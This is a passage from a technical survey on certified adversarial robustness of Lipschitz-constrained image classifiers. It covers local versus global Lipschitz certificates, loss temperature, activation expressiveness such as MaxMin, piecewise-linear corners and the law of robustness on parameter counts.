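Their Theorem 3 concerns a classifier f that predicts one of two classes by the sign of its score. Let S be a finite set of points, and suppose that local constants certify all of them:

|f(x)| > ε · L(x, ε) for every x in S.

Then there is a function g, with global Lipschitz constant L_g, that makes the same predictions on S and satisfies

|g(x)| > ε · L_g for every x in S.

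The proof first shows that any two points in S with different predictions must lie more than 2ε apart. This follows from the same midpoint argument, because each certificate fixes the label throughout a ball of radius ε.

Now divide the input space into cells, one for each point in S, so that every input belongs to the cell of its nearest point. This is a Voronoi diagram, and flat faces separate neighbouring cells. Keep only the faces between cells whose points have different labels, and call this set of faces B. Let d(x) be the distance from x to B, and define

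g(x) = ± d(x) / ε,

with the sign that f gives to the point of S nearest to x. So g is zero on B and grows linearly with distance from it.

The slope of g never exceeds 1/ε. For two inputs on opposite sides of B, the straight line between them crosses B, so their distances to B add to at most the distance between them. For two inputs on the same side, their distances to B differ by at most the distance between them, by the triangle inequality. In both cases g changes by at most 1/ε times the distance between the inputs, so ε · L_g is at most 1.

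It remains to show that |g| exceeds 1 on S. Any input on B is equally far from two points with different labels, and no point in S is nearer to it. Since those two points lie more than 2ε apart, each is more than ε from that input, and so is every other point in S. Every point in S is therefore more than ε from B, which makes |g| greater than 1 there. (The printed proof uses a separation of only ε at this step, apparently a slip, since the lemma it cites gives 2ε.)

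The clipped function on the points −1 and +1 has a local certificate of 0.9 and a global one of 0.1. For this function, B is the single point 0, and the construction gives g(x) = x/0.9. This is a constant multiple of f(x) = x, and its global certificate is 1.

The proof uses the local constants only to show that f's label does not change within each ball. The conclusion therefore holds whenever the points are robust, regardless of how, or whether, anyone has proved that they are.

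The theorem extends to more than two classes if g assigns a score of d(x)/ε to the class of the nearest point and zero to every other class. The certificate then has to use the Lipschitz constant of each difference between scores. The general formula, margin / (√2 · L), would certify a radius of only d(x)/√2, which could be less than ε.

### Distance functions are smooth everywhere

The function g gives each input the label of the nearest point in S. If S is a training set, g is a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which is a poor way to recognize photographs, so the theorem alone does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

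Yang's group argued for local smoothness using a classifier that measures an input's distance to the set of all inputs that can occur in each class. This classifier is also smooth everywhere, because moving a point changes its distance to a set by at most the length of the move.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, give a normalized version with an explicit global constant. For two classes A and B at least 2ε apart, it is

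f*(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)).

Let a and b be the distances from x to A and B, which are at least 2ε apart. The function (b − a)/(a + b) equals 1 on A and −1 on B, and its global Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε. Moving x a small distance t changes a and b by at most t each, which changes the quotient by at most about 2t/(a + b). The sum a + b is at least 2ε, because otherwise one could travel from A to B through x in less than 2ε. The global certificate at every data point is therefore at least ε, the most that this separation guarantees for any classifier.

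*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a classifier that already works well and uses its signed distance function, the distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Under a mild technical condition, this function makes the same predictions as the original classifier. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1, so its certificate at each input is exactly the distance to the boundary. In principle, then, a global constant can certify all of a classifier's robustness without changing its accuracy on new images.

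The group also worked out which labellings a global constraint excludes. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant 1 and must score at least m on one class and at most −m on the other. Such functions can produce every labelling of a finite set of points exactly when the points lie at least 2m apart. If two points are closer than that, no classifier can give them different labels and be robust to radius m at both. The global constraint therefore excludes only labellings that the robustness requirement already excludes. This result covers all functions with constant 1, however large a network they require.

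### Dividing by the Lipschitz constant

Béthune and colleagues also give a shorter argument that applies directly to networks. Every ordinary feed-forward network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody can compute it, so the network g/L has a constant of 1. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the network's predictions and its resistance to attack stay the same. Requiring a constant of 1 therefore does not restrict which classifiers these networks can represent.

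Dividing each weight matrix of a ReLU network by its spectral norm, and adjusting the biases to match, gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without changing the network's predictions. But many constrained networks, including those in Béthune and colleagues' experiments, use orthogonal weight matrices. These must preserve lengths, which is a stricter requirement than not stretching them. Béthune and colleagues concede that nobody has proved that such networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1, though they had not found one that their networks failed to fit.

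Dividing a network's outputs by a constant, like halving one layer's weights, leaves every certified radius unchanged, so the certificates of an ordinary ResNet with a product bound of 10¹⁰ stay useless. The rescaling argument answers the claim that a low Lipschitz constant alone prevents accurate classification. It does not show that a network can be both accurate and have large certified radii; that requires the arguments from distance.

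### Why accuracy still falls

If accurate classifiers with constant 1 exist, why do constrained networks often classify worse? Béthune and colleagues blame the loss function. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where τ is a setting they call the temperature, which standard software fixes at 1. In an unconstrained network τ matters little, since training can enlarge the scores by enlarging the weights. With a constant of 1, the scores of two images cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so τ determines how large a margin must be before the loss treats an image as settled.

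An image that the network classifies correctly with a score of 0.141 has just enough margin to certify a radius of 36/255. At τ = 1, the network's predicted probability for the correct class is about 0.54 and the loss is 0.63, hardly better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Training therefore keeps pushing to widen this margin, even if that means misclassifying a harder image. At τ = 16, the probability is about 0.91 and the loss is 0.10, so training is driven more by the images that are still misclassified.

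As τ approaches 0, the loss becomes linear in the score, and training maximizes the average margin, where misclassified images have negative margins. The classifier with the largest average margin can be very inaccurate. In one of the group's examples, points of the two classes alternate along a line, with gaps of 3 and 1 in turn. The function that maximizes the average margin rises by 3 across each wide gap and can fall by at most 1 across each narrow one, so it rises overall. A single threshold then separates the classes in only one place. With 20 points in each class, its accuracy is at most 52.5%, although some function with Lipschitz constant 1 classifies all 40 correctly.

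Their main test of capacity used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with every label replaced by a random one. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them. They used two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons and a normalized output layer, with about 4.3 million weights. With τ = 256, the network fitted 99.9% of the training images and had a Lipschitz bound of 1.002. A different loss, which combines the average margin with a penalty on margins below 36/255, gave 99.8% training accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at that radius. Robust accuracy fell to 19% at 72/255. Test accuracy was 1%, as expected with random labels. A globally constrained network of moderate size therefore had nearly enough capacity to memorize a training set at the usual radius of 36/255, but memorizing is a different task from recognizing new photographs.

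On CIFAR-10 with its real labels, the group trained a convolutional network of 1.6 million parameters at several temperatures τ. Raising τ from 0.25 to 2 increased clean accuracy from 40.6% to 56.8% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 37.0% to 44.6%. At τ = 8, clean accuracy reached 62.8%, but certified accuracy dropped to 30.8%. The best temperature for certified accuracy depends on the radius, and at 108/255 it was 0.5. A separate network, trained with data augmentation and tuned for accuracy, reached 88.2% on unperturbed images.

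In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) treat the temperature and the Lipschitz constant L as a single setting, since multiplying every score by 4 inside the loss has the same effect as allowing L to be 4. They trained constrained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. The certified radius is 36/255, and each figure is a mean over three runs.

| Lipschitz limit L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
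|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

Going from L = 1 to L = 4 improved both clean and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy accounts for L, so these gains did not come from weakening the certificates. The network with L = 1 did badly because the loss was on the wrong scale, as Béthune and colleagues had argued. Above L = 4, clean accuracy continued to rise while certified accuracy fell, and no choice of scale removed that trade-off.

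The scale must be right during training, because rescaling a finished network can make its stated probabilities more realistic but doesn't change its predictions or certified radii. Chiron and colleagues rescaled their finished network with L = 1 and found that its probabilities were most realistic when the scores were multiplied by about 1.85. Among networks trained at different limits, the one with the most realistic probabilities had L near 32.

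LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) searches for this value automatically. After each pass through the training data, it checks the network's confidence on held-out images, tightening L if the network is overconfident and relaxing it if underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to nearly the same result. Certified accuracy at that L was only 34.5%, so choosing L to get realistic probabilities works poorly for anyone who mainly wants certificates. Requiring an extra margin of 3 in the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1%, with clean accuracy at 76.9%.

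### How close the bounds come after training

In the proof of Theorem 3, g has the same local and global constants. Leino and colleagues measured how close their trained networks come to this. They compared the global product bound with the steepest slope that a search could find anywhere, and with the steepest slope found within the robustness radius of a test image, averaged over 100 images. The GloRo networks in this table used MaxMin activations.

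| Dataset and training | Global product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Mean steepest slope near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Including the product bound in the training loss removed nearly all of its excess over the local estimate. On MNIST, the bound fell from about 3,000 times the local estimate to about 3 times. With the same training, it was about 4 times the local estimate on CIFAR-10 and 16 times on Tiny ImageNet. These ratios may be too high, because the searches that produce the local estimate can miss steep places, especially with larger images.

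The ReLU versions of GloRo had smaller gaps on all three datasets (a factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 5 on Tiny ImageNet) but lower certified accuracy.

Replacing the CIFAR-10 network's product bound with the steepest slope found would raise its certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The true global constant is at least as large as any slope found, so an exact global constant could certify at most 64%. The network withstood the group's attacks on 69.2% of test images, and no certificate could exceed that figure. A perfect local certificate could therefore add at most about 11 percentage points, and tightening the global bound could supply up to about half of that gain.

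### From existence to a trained network

Theorem 3 proves that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't bound the size of the network needed to represent it. The Voronoi diagram of 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions can have an enormous number of faces, and g depends on the distance to every face that separates different labels. Béthune and colleagues trained a constrained network with five layers of 128 neurons to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a very jagged curve, but only in two dimensions. Li and colleagues doubt that networks can approximate f* efficiently when the input has many dimensions, and they support this doubt by proving lower bounds on the number of parameters.

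Training may also fail to find a suitable network even when one exists. Leino and colleagues concede this, and add that the product bound may be too loose to certify inputs that the true global constant would certify. Their results are consistent with both problems. Their CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of that loss was avoidable.

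The experiments with different values of L give a partial answer. At L = 128, the constrained ResNet-18 had almost no certified robustness, yet its clean accuracy was still 4.4 points below the 93.0% of an ordinary ResNet-18. By the rescaling argument, some function with constant 128 makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary network. The gap must therefore come from the constrained architecture or its training, not from the limit on the Lipschitz constant itself.

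## The case that loose bounds and piecewise-linear layers waste the capacity

One possible reason constrained networks lose accuracy is that the product bound can exceed the steepest slope of the function the network computes. Another is that ReLU and MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, while the distance to a decision boundary generally has curved level sets.

### What a fold costs

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster et al., 2018) first examines how much a global Lipschitz constant could certify. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at a Euclidean distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Some function with a global constant of 2/4.58 therefore certifies all of these images at radius 2.29, about 16 times the usual radius of 36/255.

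Training fell far short of such limits. The group trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalized its product bound. The penalty enlarged the certified region, but heavier penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting, and extra capacity or longer training made little difference.

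Their explanation starts from the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1) and the second adds the two results. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2 and every certificate is half as large as it should be.

Other weights do not help, at least with one hidden layer. Each neuron contributes v·ReLU(wx + b), which has slope vw on one side of its threshold and 0 on the other. The slopes of the neurons active far to the right must sum to 1, and the slopes of those active far to the left must sum to −1. No neuron with a nonzero slope is active at both ends, so the absolute values |vw| add up to at least 2. The product of the two layer norms is at least as large as that sum.

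More folds widen the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network of one variable with any depth and product bound k, the sizes of all the changes in slope plus the steepness at the two far ends total at most 2k. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which gives k ≥ 2 again. A zigzag with n folds and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 2n + 2, so its product bound is at least n + 1 although its true constant is still 1. No finite bound is enough for sin x. A network trained under this bound must have fewer folds to keep its certificates, however many neurons it has.

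The theorem uses the matrix ∞-norm, which is induced by measuring vectors by their largest coordinate. The paper extends it to spectral norms through an inequality that fails for the column (1, −1), whose spectral norm is √2 and whose ∞-norm is 1. With one hidden layer, however, the same count of folds holds for spectral norms, by the argument about slopes at the two ends.

Bounding two layers jointly removes some of the looseness. It gives a bound of exactly 1 for the absolute value function, and on MNIST it led to better certificates than the product bound. The network trained this way also had more variation in its slope than the product bound would have allowed. But the joint bound is still too high when two neurons can never be active together, because it assumes they can.

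### Keeping gradients at full length

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) changed the activation function but kept the product bound. Their MaxMin activation sorts the pair x/√2 and −x/√2 into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine these into |x|. Both linear layers now have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|.

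The general principle is gradient-norm preservation. Backpropagation computes the slope of the output with respect to the input by multiplying a gradient vector by each layer's derivative, from the last layer to the first. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no step can lengthen this vector, so the function can have slope 1 only if every step preserves the vector's length. ReLU deletes the entries that belong to inactive neurons, which shortens the vector unless those entries are already zero. MaxMin only rearranges the entries, so the length stays the same.

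Anil and colleagues studied networks in which every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the activation acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and never stretches distances. They proved that such a network must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. In the last hidden layer, a neuron whose activation has a slope below 1 would shorten the gradient unless its outgoing weight is zero. Every neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight therefore acts linearly, so the last two layers merge into one, and the argument repeats down to the input. The result covers ReLU and smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid.

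The weight matrices must also preserve lengths, so these networks use orthogonal matrices. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) adds that an orthogonal layer preserves the length of every gradient only if it has no more outputs than inputs.

Anil's group measured the effect on a task with a known best answer. They chose pairs of probability distributions for which the best separating function is a cone of slope 1, then trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 to maximize the difference between their average outputs on the two distributions. The largest possible difference is 1.

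| Input dimensions | Depth | ReLU | MaxMin | Sorting the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

MaxMin can express everything that a full sort can, so its lower scores reflect depth and training. ReLU's deficit is more basic. When the group trained ReLU networks on MNIST under Lipschitz limits, tighter limits forced more neurons to stay active, and in the worst case about 10% were active on every training image. These neurons were linear on those images, which wasted capacity, though the group couldn't tell how much this hurt the classifier.

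### What MaxMin still cannot express

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1, but their proof requires constraints on a matrix norm other than the spectral norm. They left the question open for the spectral norm.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent exactly. The function rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and then rises with slope 1 again. Up to rotations, MaxMin leaves one coordinate unchanged and takes the absolute value of the other. The first time a network does this, it folds the line and moves pairs of points on opposite sides of the fold closer together by a fixed proportion. Later layers can't restore the lost distance. The target's average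 slope over long stretches approaches 1, so a network that has lost this distance can't match it. MaxMin networks with three layers of width 40 also failed to fit the function on the interval from −3 to 3.

Prach and Lampert's remedy is an activation with three linear pieces and trainable thresholds, which lets networks represent any piecewise-linear function of one variable with Lipschitz constant 1. They compared it with MaxMin in nine combinations of dataset and layer type. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose in seven, but the changes ranged only from −0.6 to +0.9 percentage points. They conclude that the missing expressiveness matters little in practice and that constrained networks may have some other fundamental restriction.

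ReLU itself may not be the problem either. A residual layer adds its input to its output. For example, the layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|. Adding the Lipschitz constants of its two parts gives a bound of 3, but the constant of the whole layer is 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) develops a theory of constrained residual layers, and Brau and colleagues report that ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any scalar-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded set. The obstacle that Huster's group found therefore comes from combining ReLU with plain layers and the product bound.

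### A corner and an arc

A network with an exact Lipschitz bound can still fail to certify robust points. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) assumes that the global constant is known exactly and asks whether certification can then be complete. He calls certification complete for a family of functions if, for every decision boundary in the family, some function in the family implements that boundary and certifies all points at least ε from it and no others.

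The answer is yes for Lipschitz functions in general. The proof uses the distance from the boundary as the score, much as Béthune and colleagues did. The result strengthens an earlier theorem by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, which covered only a finite set of points.

In a piecewise-linear network, a global Lipschitz constant cannot certify exactly the points that are at least ε from the decision boundary if that boundary has a corner. The edge of the certified region is a level curve of the margin, which consists of straight segments in these networks, but the points at distance ε from a corner form an arc.

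Leino's example is the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0 in the plane, which separates the quadrant where both coordinates are negative from the other three. A MaxMin network with two neurons computes max(x₁, x₂) directly, and its product bound is exactly 1. In the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, the nearest boundary point is the origin, so the true distance is √(x₁² + x₂²). The point (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is therefore 1.13ε from the boundary, but its score is only 0.8ε, so it gets no certificate at radius ε.

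### Two neurons, twenty, two hundred

To see how much capacity would fix this, Leino placed data around the same corner, with one class following the arc at a distance of exactly ε. Two neurons can represent a boundary that classifies every point robustly. He then used the GloRo method with ε = 0.5 to train networks with one hidden layer of MaxMin neurons.

With two neurons, the trained network blunted the corner. With 20, it certified more points than the hand-built two-neuron network, but it still blunted the corner and its level curves didn't bend closely enough around the data. With 200 neurons, 100 times the minimum, certified accuracy was nearly 100%. The learned boundary differed from the original but left the same margin.

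If a network is too small to round its level curves, training may blunt the decision boundary itself. In other experiments, a shortage of capacity can therefore appear as misclassified images rather than as robust predictions that lack a certificate. Leino suggests that this contributes to the low clean accuracy of certified networks.

The factor of 100 is rough, because Leino tried no size between 20 and 200, used one training recipe and gave every network a single hidden layer. The geometry alone requires a much smaller increase. For example, the score can be the largest of the input's inner products with five unit vectors at angles of 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°. This function has the same boundary, a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a score within 2% of the true distance everywhere. Leino measures capacity by the number of linear pieces, which rises only from two to five. But one layer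 that computes all five inner products has a spectral norm of about 1.93, so a product bound would nearly halve the certificates. The 200 neurons may therefore have been needed to compensate for the product bound and imperfect training as well as the corner.

### Corners in many dimensions

Two dimensions may understate the problem. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular half-spaces meet, and looks at the cube of width ε just opposite it. If the level surfaces run parallel to the faces, the network certifies no point in the cube, because no coordinate there exceeds ε. The points that are truly not robust are only those within ε of the corner. They fill a fraction

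π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d)

of the cube, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The fraction is 79% for d = 2, 52% for d = 3 and 0.25% for d = 10. In ten dimensions, then, nearly the whole cube is robust but uncertified. Its far corner lies √d · ε from the boundary, which for d = 100 is ten times the required radius.

Rounding such a corner also takes many more pieces. When d = 10, a score that is the largest of a set of linear functions, like the five above, needs at least about 4,000 of them to stay within 2% of the true distance. However, a deep network can produce many pieces from few neurons by folding the space repeatedly.

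The volume calculation treats every point in the cube alike, but certified accuracy depends on where the images are. An image at distance R from the corner has a score of at least R/√d, so it can be certified without rounding the corner if R is at least √d · ε. Leino's synthetic data left no such slack, but real images may have plenty. If the boundary ran midway between the classes, most CIFAR-10 images would lie at least 2.29 from it, and at ε = 36/255 they could be certified without rounding a corner of up to about 260 half-spaces. Trained boundaries may come much closer to the images, and Leino does not measure how many sharp corners they have near the images.

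Leino also worries that training rewards a network for rounding its level curves only where this helps on a training image. A test image near another part of the boundary may then lack a certificate even though the prediction is correct and robust. As evidence, he cites the poorer generalization of certified accuracy. But Huster's group had found similar certificates on training and validation data, and Prach and Lampert also consider fitting the training data the bigger difficulty for constrained networks. Leino's worry may apply mainly to networks large enough to fit their training set.

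### Whether a local constant avoids the corner

Corners require extra capacity between the boundary and the data, within about ε of the points that need a certificate. This is evidence against the view that all the wasted capacity goes to inputs that never occur, such as images of static. Leino adds that this extra capacity comes on top of the parameters a network needs to learn a robust boundary.

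Leino proved that even exact local constants are not complete for piecewise-linear networks. If the local constant is the same at every point that lies exactly ε from the boundary, it does no better at those points than a global constant. If it varies, it must jump, because a piecewise-linear network has only finitely many slopes. A point just on the steeper side of a jump lies ε from the boundary but is certified only for a smaller radius.

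The theorem doesn't measure how much is lost, and the loss can be very small. If we multiply max(x₁, x₂) by a large number k and clip the result at −1 and 1, the function is flat except in a thin band around the boundary. Every point farther than ε + √2/k from the boundary has a ball of radius ε in which the function is constant, so an exact local Lipschitz constant certifies it. Only a thin strip of robust points remains uncertified, and the level curves don't have to be rounded.

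However, exact local constants are hard to compute, and bounds that are easier to compute can reintroduce the problem at the corner. Suppose a method bounds each coordinate separately. At the point (0.8ε, 0.8ε), it allows both coordinates to fall by ε at once, to −0.2ε, although that would take a Euclidean change of √2 · ε. The method therefore cannot rule out a change of label. A local certificate for the same corner can be almost perfect or no better than the global one, depending on how it is calculated.

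### The smooth activations that Leino proposed

Leino proposes replacing piecewise-linear activations with smooth ones that also preserve gradients. As indirect evidence, he points to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The averaging produces curved boundaries, and the method certifies more images than deterministic methods. But its guarantee is only statistical, and it differs from Lipschitz training in so many other ways that its success is weak evidence that curvature helps.

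The two requirements also conflict. If an activation has as many outputs as inputs, varies smoothly and preserves the length of every gradient, it can only rotate, reflect or shift its input, so it is linear apart from the shift. A curved activation must give up one of these properties. One candidate replaces several numbers with their Euclidean length, √(x₁² + x₂² + …). It has fewer outputs than inputs, its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at zero, and its level curves are round.

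*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), one of the strongest Lipschitz classifiers, already contains such a step. Just before the final classification, it takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all image positions, so the network as a whole is not piecewise linear. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson chose this pooling to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 and did not present it as a way to remove corners. The other layers use a piecewise-linear activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, and MaxMin is a special case of this activation.

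Outside classification, *Sandwich Slice* (2026) compares three families of functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on an optimal transport problem. A family with trainable frequencies reached an average slope of 0.998, but only the network with sorting activations both used nearly all of its permitted slope and matched the target shape, with a maximum error of 0.025. So a piecewise-linear network can follow a smooth target closely when the problem is small. No one seems to have run the decisive test of Leino's proposal yet, which is to train the same classifier with smooth and with piecewise-linear activations and compare certified accuracy at equal size.

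## How many parameters each kind of smoothness needs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proved that a globally smooth classifier exists whenever a locally smooth one does, but they did not bound its size. If global smoothness wastes capacity, a network that is smooth everywhere should need more parameters than one that is robust only around its training points. Researchers have bounded both parameter counts, though under different assumptions.

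### The law of robustness

About n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations, so about n parameters should be enough to fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit can take far more. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and suppose that a function f with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − γ, so that it fits part of the noise. Then, with high probability over the choice of training data, the global Lipschitz constant of f is at least of order

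(γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training points and d is the number of input dimensions. With γ and σ fixed, keeping the Lipschitz constant below a fixed level takes on the order of nd parameters, d times as many as an ordinary fit. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on random inputs. For a function with constant L, the probability of a value at least t away from the average is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution.
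- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes f only slightly at every input. Networks of fixed depth satisfy this if their weights grow no faster than a polynomial in n and d.
- The dimension d is large compared with L²σ²/γ². Dropping this condition costs only the factor 1/σ in the bound.

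Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy isoperimetry, and so do high-dimensional Gaussians scaled so that inputs have length about 1. For example, if c = 1, L = 1 and d = 3,072, the function differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in a million.

The noise assumption is necessary because without it the true relationship might itself be smooth, and a family containing only that function would fit the data perfectly with no adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. The law still applies to distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, because the theorem covers every function the small network can represent, regardless of how it is found.

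### Why a small family cannot fit smoothly

The proof is simplest when the labels are random signs, +1 or −1, and the fit is exact. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn. At least one of the values +1 and −1 is at least 1 away from the average of f. By isoperimetry, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n labels have that value, so f fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

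Now take a family of M such functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact called the union bound. That sum is

M · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log M − nd/L²),

which is tiny unless log M is at least about nd/L². A family with p real parameters is infinite, but a finite grid of parameter values comes close to every member of it, and for such a grid log M is about p times a logarithm. So p has to be at least about nd/L², which is the law rearranged.

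A function f that fits the labels only approximately, but with error below the noise level, must still correlate with the noise. The average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ must be at least γ/4, where zᵢ is the noise in the i-th label. For a smooth function fixed in advance, isoperimetry makes this correlation just as unlikely as an exact fit.

### A smooth function that stores the training set

Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are also enough. Their function is a sum of bumps,

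f(x) = Σ yᵢ · g(‖x − xᵢ‖),

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Random points on the unit sphere in many dimensions lie about √2 apart, and with high probability no two are closer than 1 as long as n is at most polynomial in d. At each training point only that point's own bump is nonzero, so f fits every label, and its global Lipschitz constant is bounded by a number that doesn't depend on n or d. The function's parameters are simply the coordinates and labels of the training points, n(d + 1) numbers in all.

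A steeper function needs fewer parameters. Projecting all inputs onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(k/d). The bumps must become narrower by the same factor, so the slope rises to about √(d/k). The function then has only p = nk parameters, so its slope is about √(nd/p), which matches the order in the law. This works for k from about log n up to d, so the law is essentially tight over that range.

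In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) uses a two-layer ReLU network instead of a sum of bumps. For well-separated data in many dimensions, the network fits the labels with a bounded global Lipschitz constant. It has two neurons per training point, so for *n* points in *d* dimensions it has about 2*nd* weights, which is again of order *nd*.

### A tiny average slope

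The law limits only the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels while its squared slope, averaged over the input distribution, is exponentially small. The sum of bumps is an example, because a new random input almost never lands inside a bump, and outside the bumps the function is flat at zero.

The remark doesn't show that local robustness needs few parameters. The function in this example is smooth at typical inputs and steep only in rare places, but those places surround the training points. A local certificate depends on the steepest slope within a ball around one particular input, and an average over all inputs can miss that slope completely.

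### Other data and larger weights

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a version of the law of robustness for any distribution on a bounded set and for distances other than Euclidean. They replace isoperimetry with an inequality that doesn't depend on the dimension, so the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to order γ·√(n/p). Under this weaker bound, keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded requires at least about n parameters instead of nd.

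Wu and colleagues suggest that n parameters may be enough, citing CIFAR-10, which networks with about a million parameters can fit robustly. Their theorem does not settle this. Its bound is lower because it must also hold for distributions that are easy to fit, such as points spread along a line, and isoperimetric data still require nd parameters. They also present the theorem as a proof, for weights of moderate size, of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks. But the conjecture counts neurons, each with about d parameters, so their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

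Another theorem in the same paper applies to models of any size or form. Any function that fits n training points in d dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ·n^(1/d), because points in a bounded space get closer together as n grows. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.0035. The theorem becomes informative only when n is exponential in d.

The limit on the size of the weights matters more, because without one a three-layer network can violate the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke describe such a network with a single adjustable parameter. It fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels, although its Lipschitz constant stays below order d^(3/2). The parameter selects one function from an enormous list and can be as large as 2^(2^d).

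Two-layer networks do not need a limit on weight size for the lower bound to hold, at least with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Shmalo proved that a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons has a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ·√(n/m), up to one logarithm, whatever the size of its weights. Each neuron folds the function along a flat surface. At a typical point on that surface no other neuron folds the function, so the slope changes there by exactly that neuron's coefficient. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L, so no coefficient can exceed 2L in size, however large the original weights were. The same bound holds with m replaced by the number of distinct folds, so adding neurons that duplicate or cancel one another does not lower it.

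*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes other assumptions. It extends the law to a wider class of distributions, to mixtures whose components differ in how strongly they concentrate, to inputs that depend on one another in time, and to functions with several outputs. The last case is the relevant one for classifiers. With K outputs, the bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of √K, unless the label noise is independent of the input, in which case the bound does not fall.

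### From the training set to new inputs

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant and leaves open how the function performs on new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect it to robust test error. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error T. Moving an input by at most r changes f by at most Lr, so the worst-case training error is at most (√T + Lr)². The test error cannot be lower than the noise σ². The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

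σ² − (√T + Lr)².

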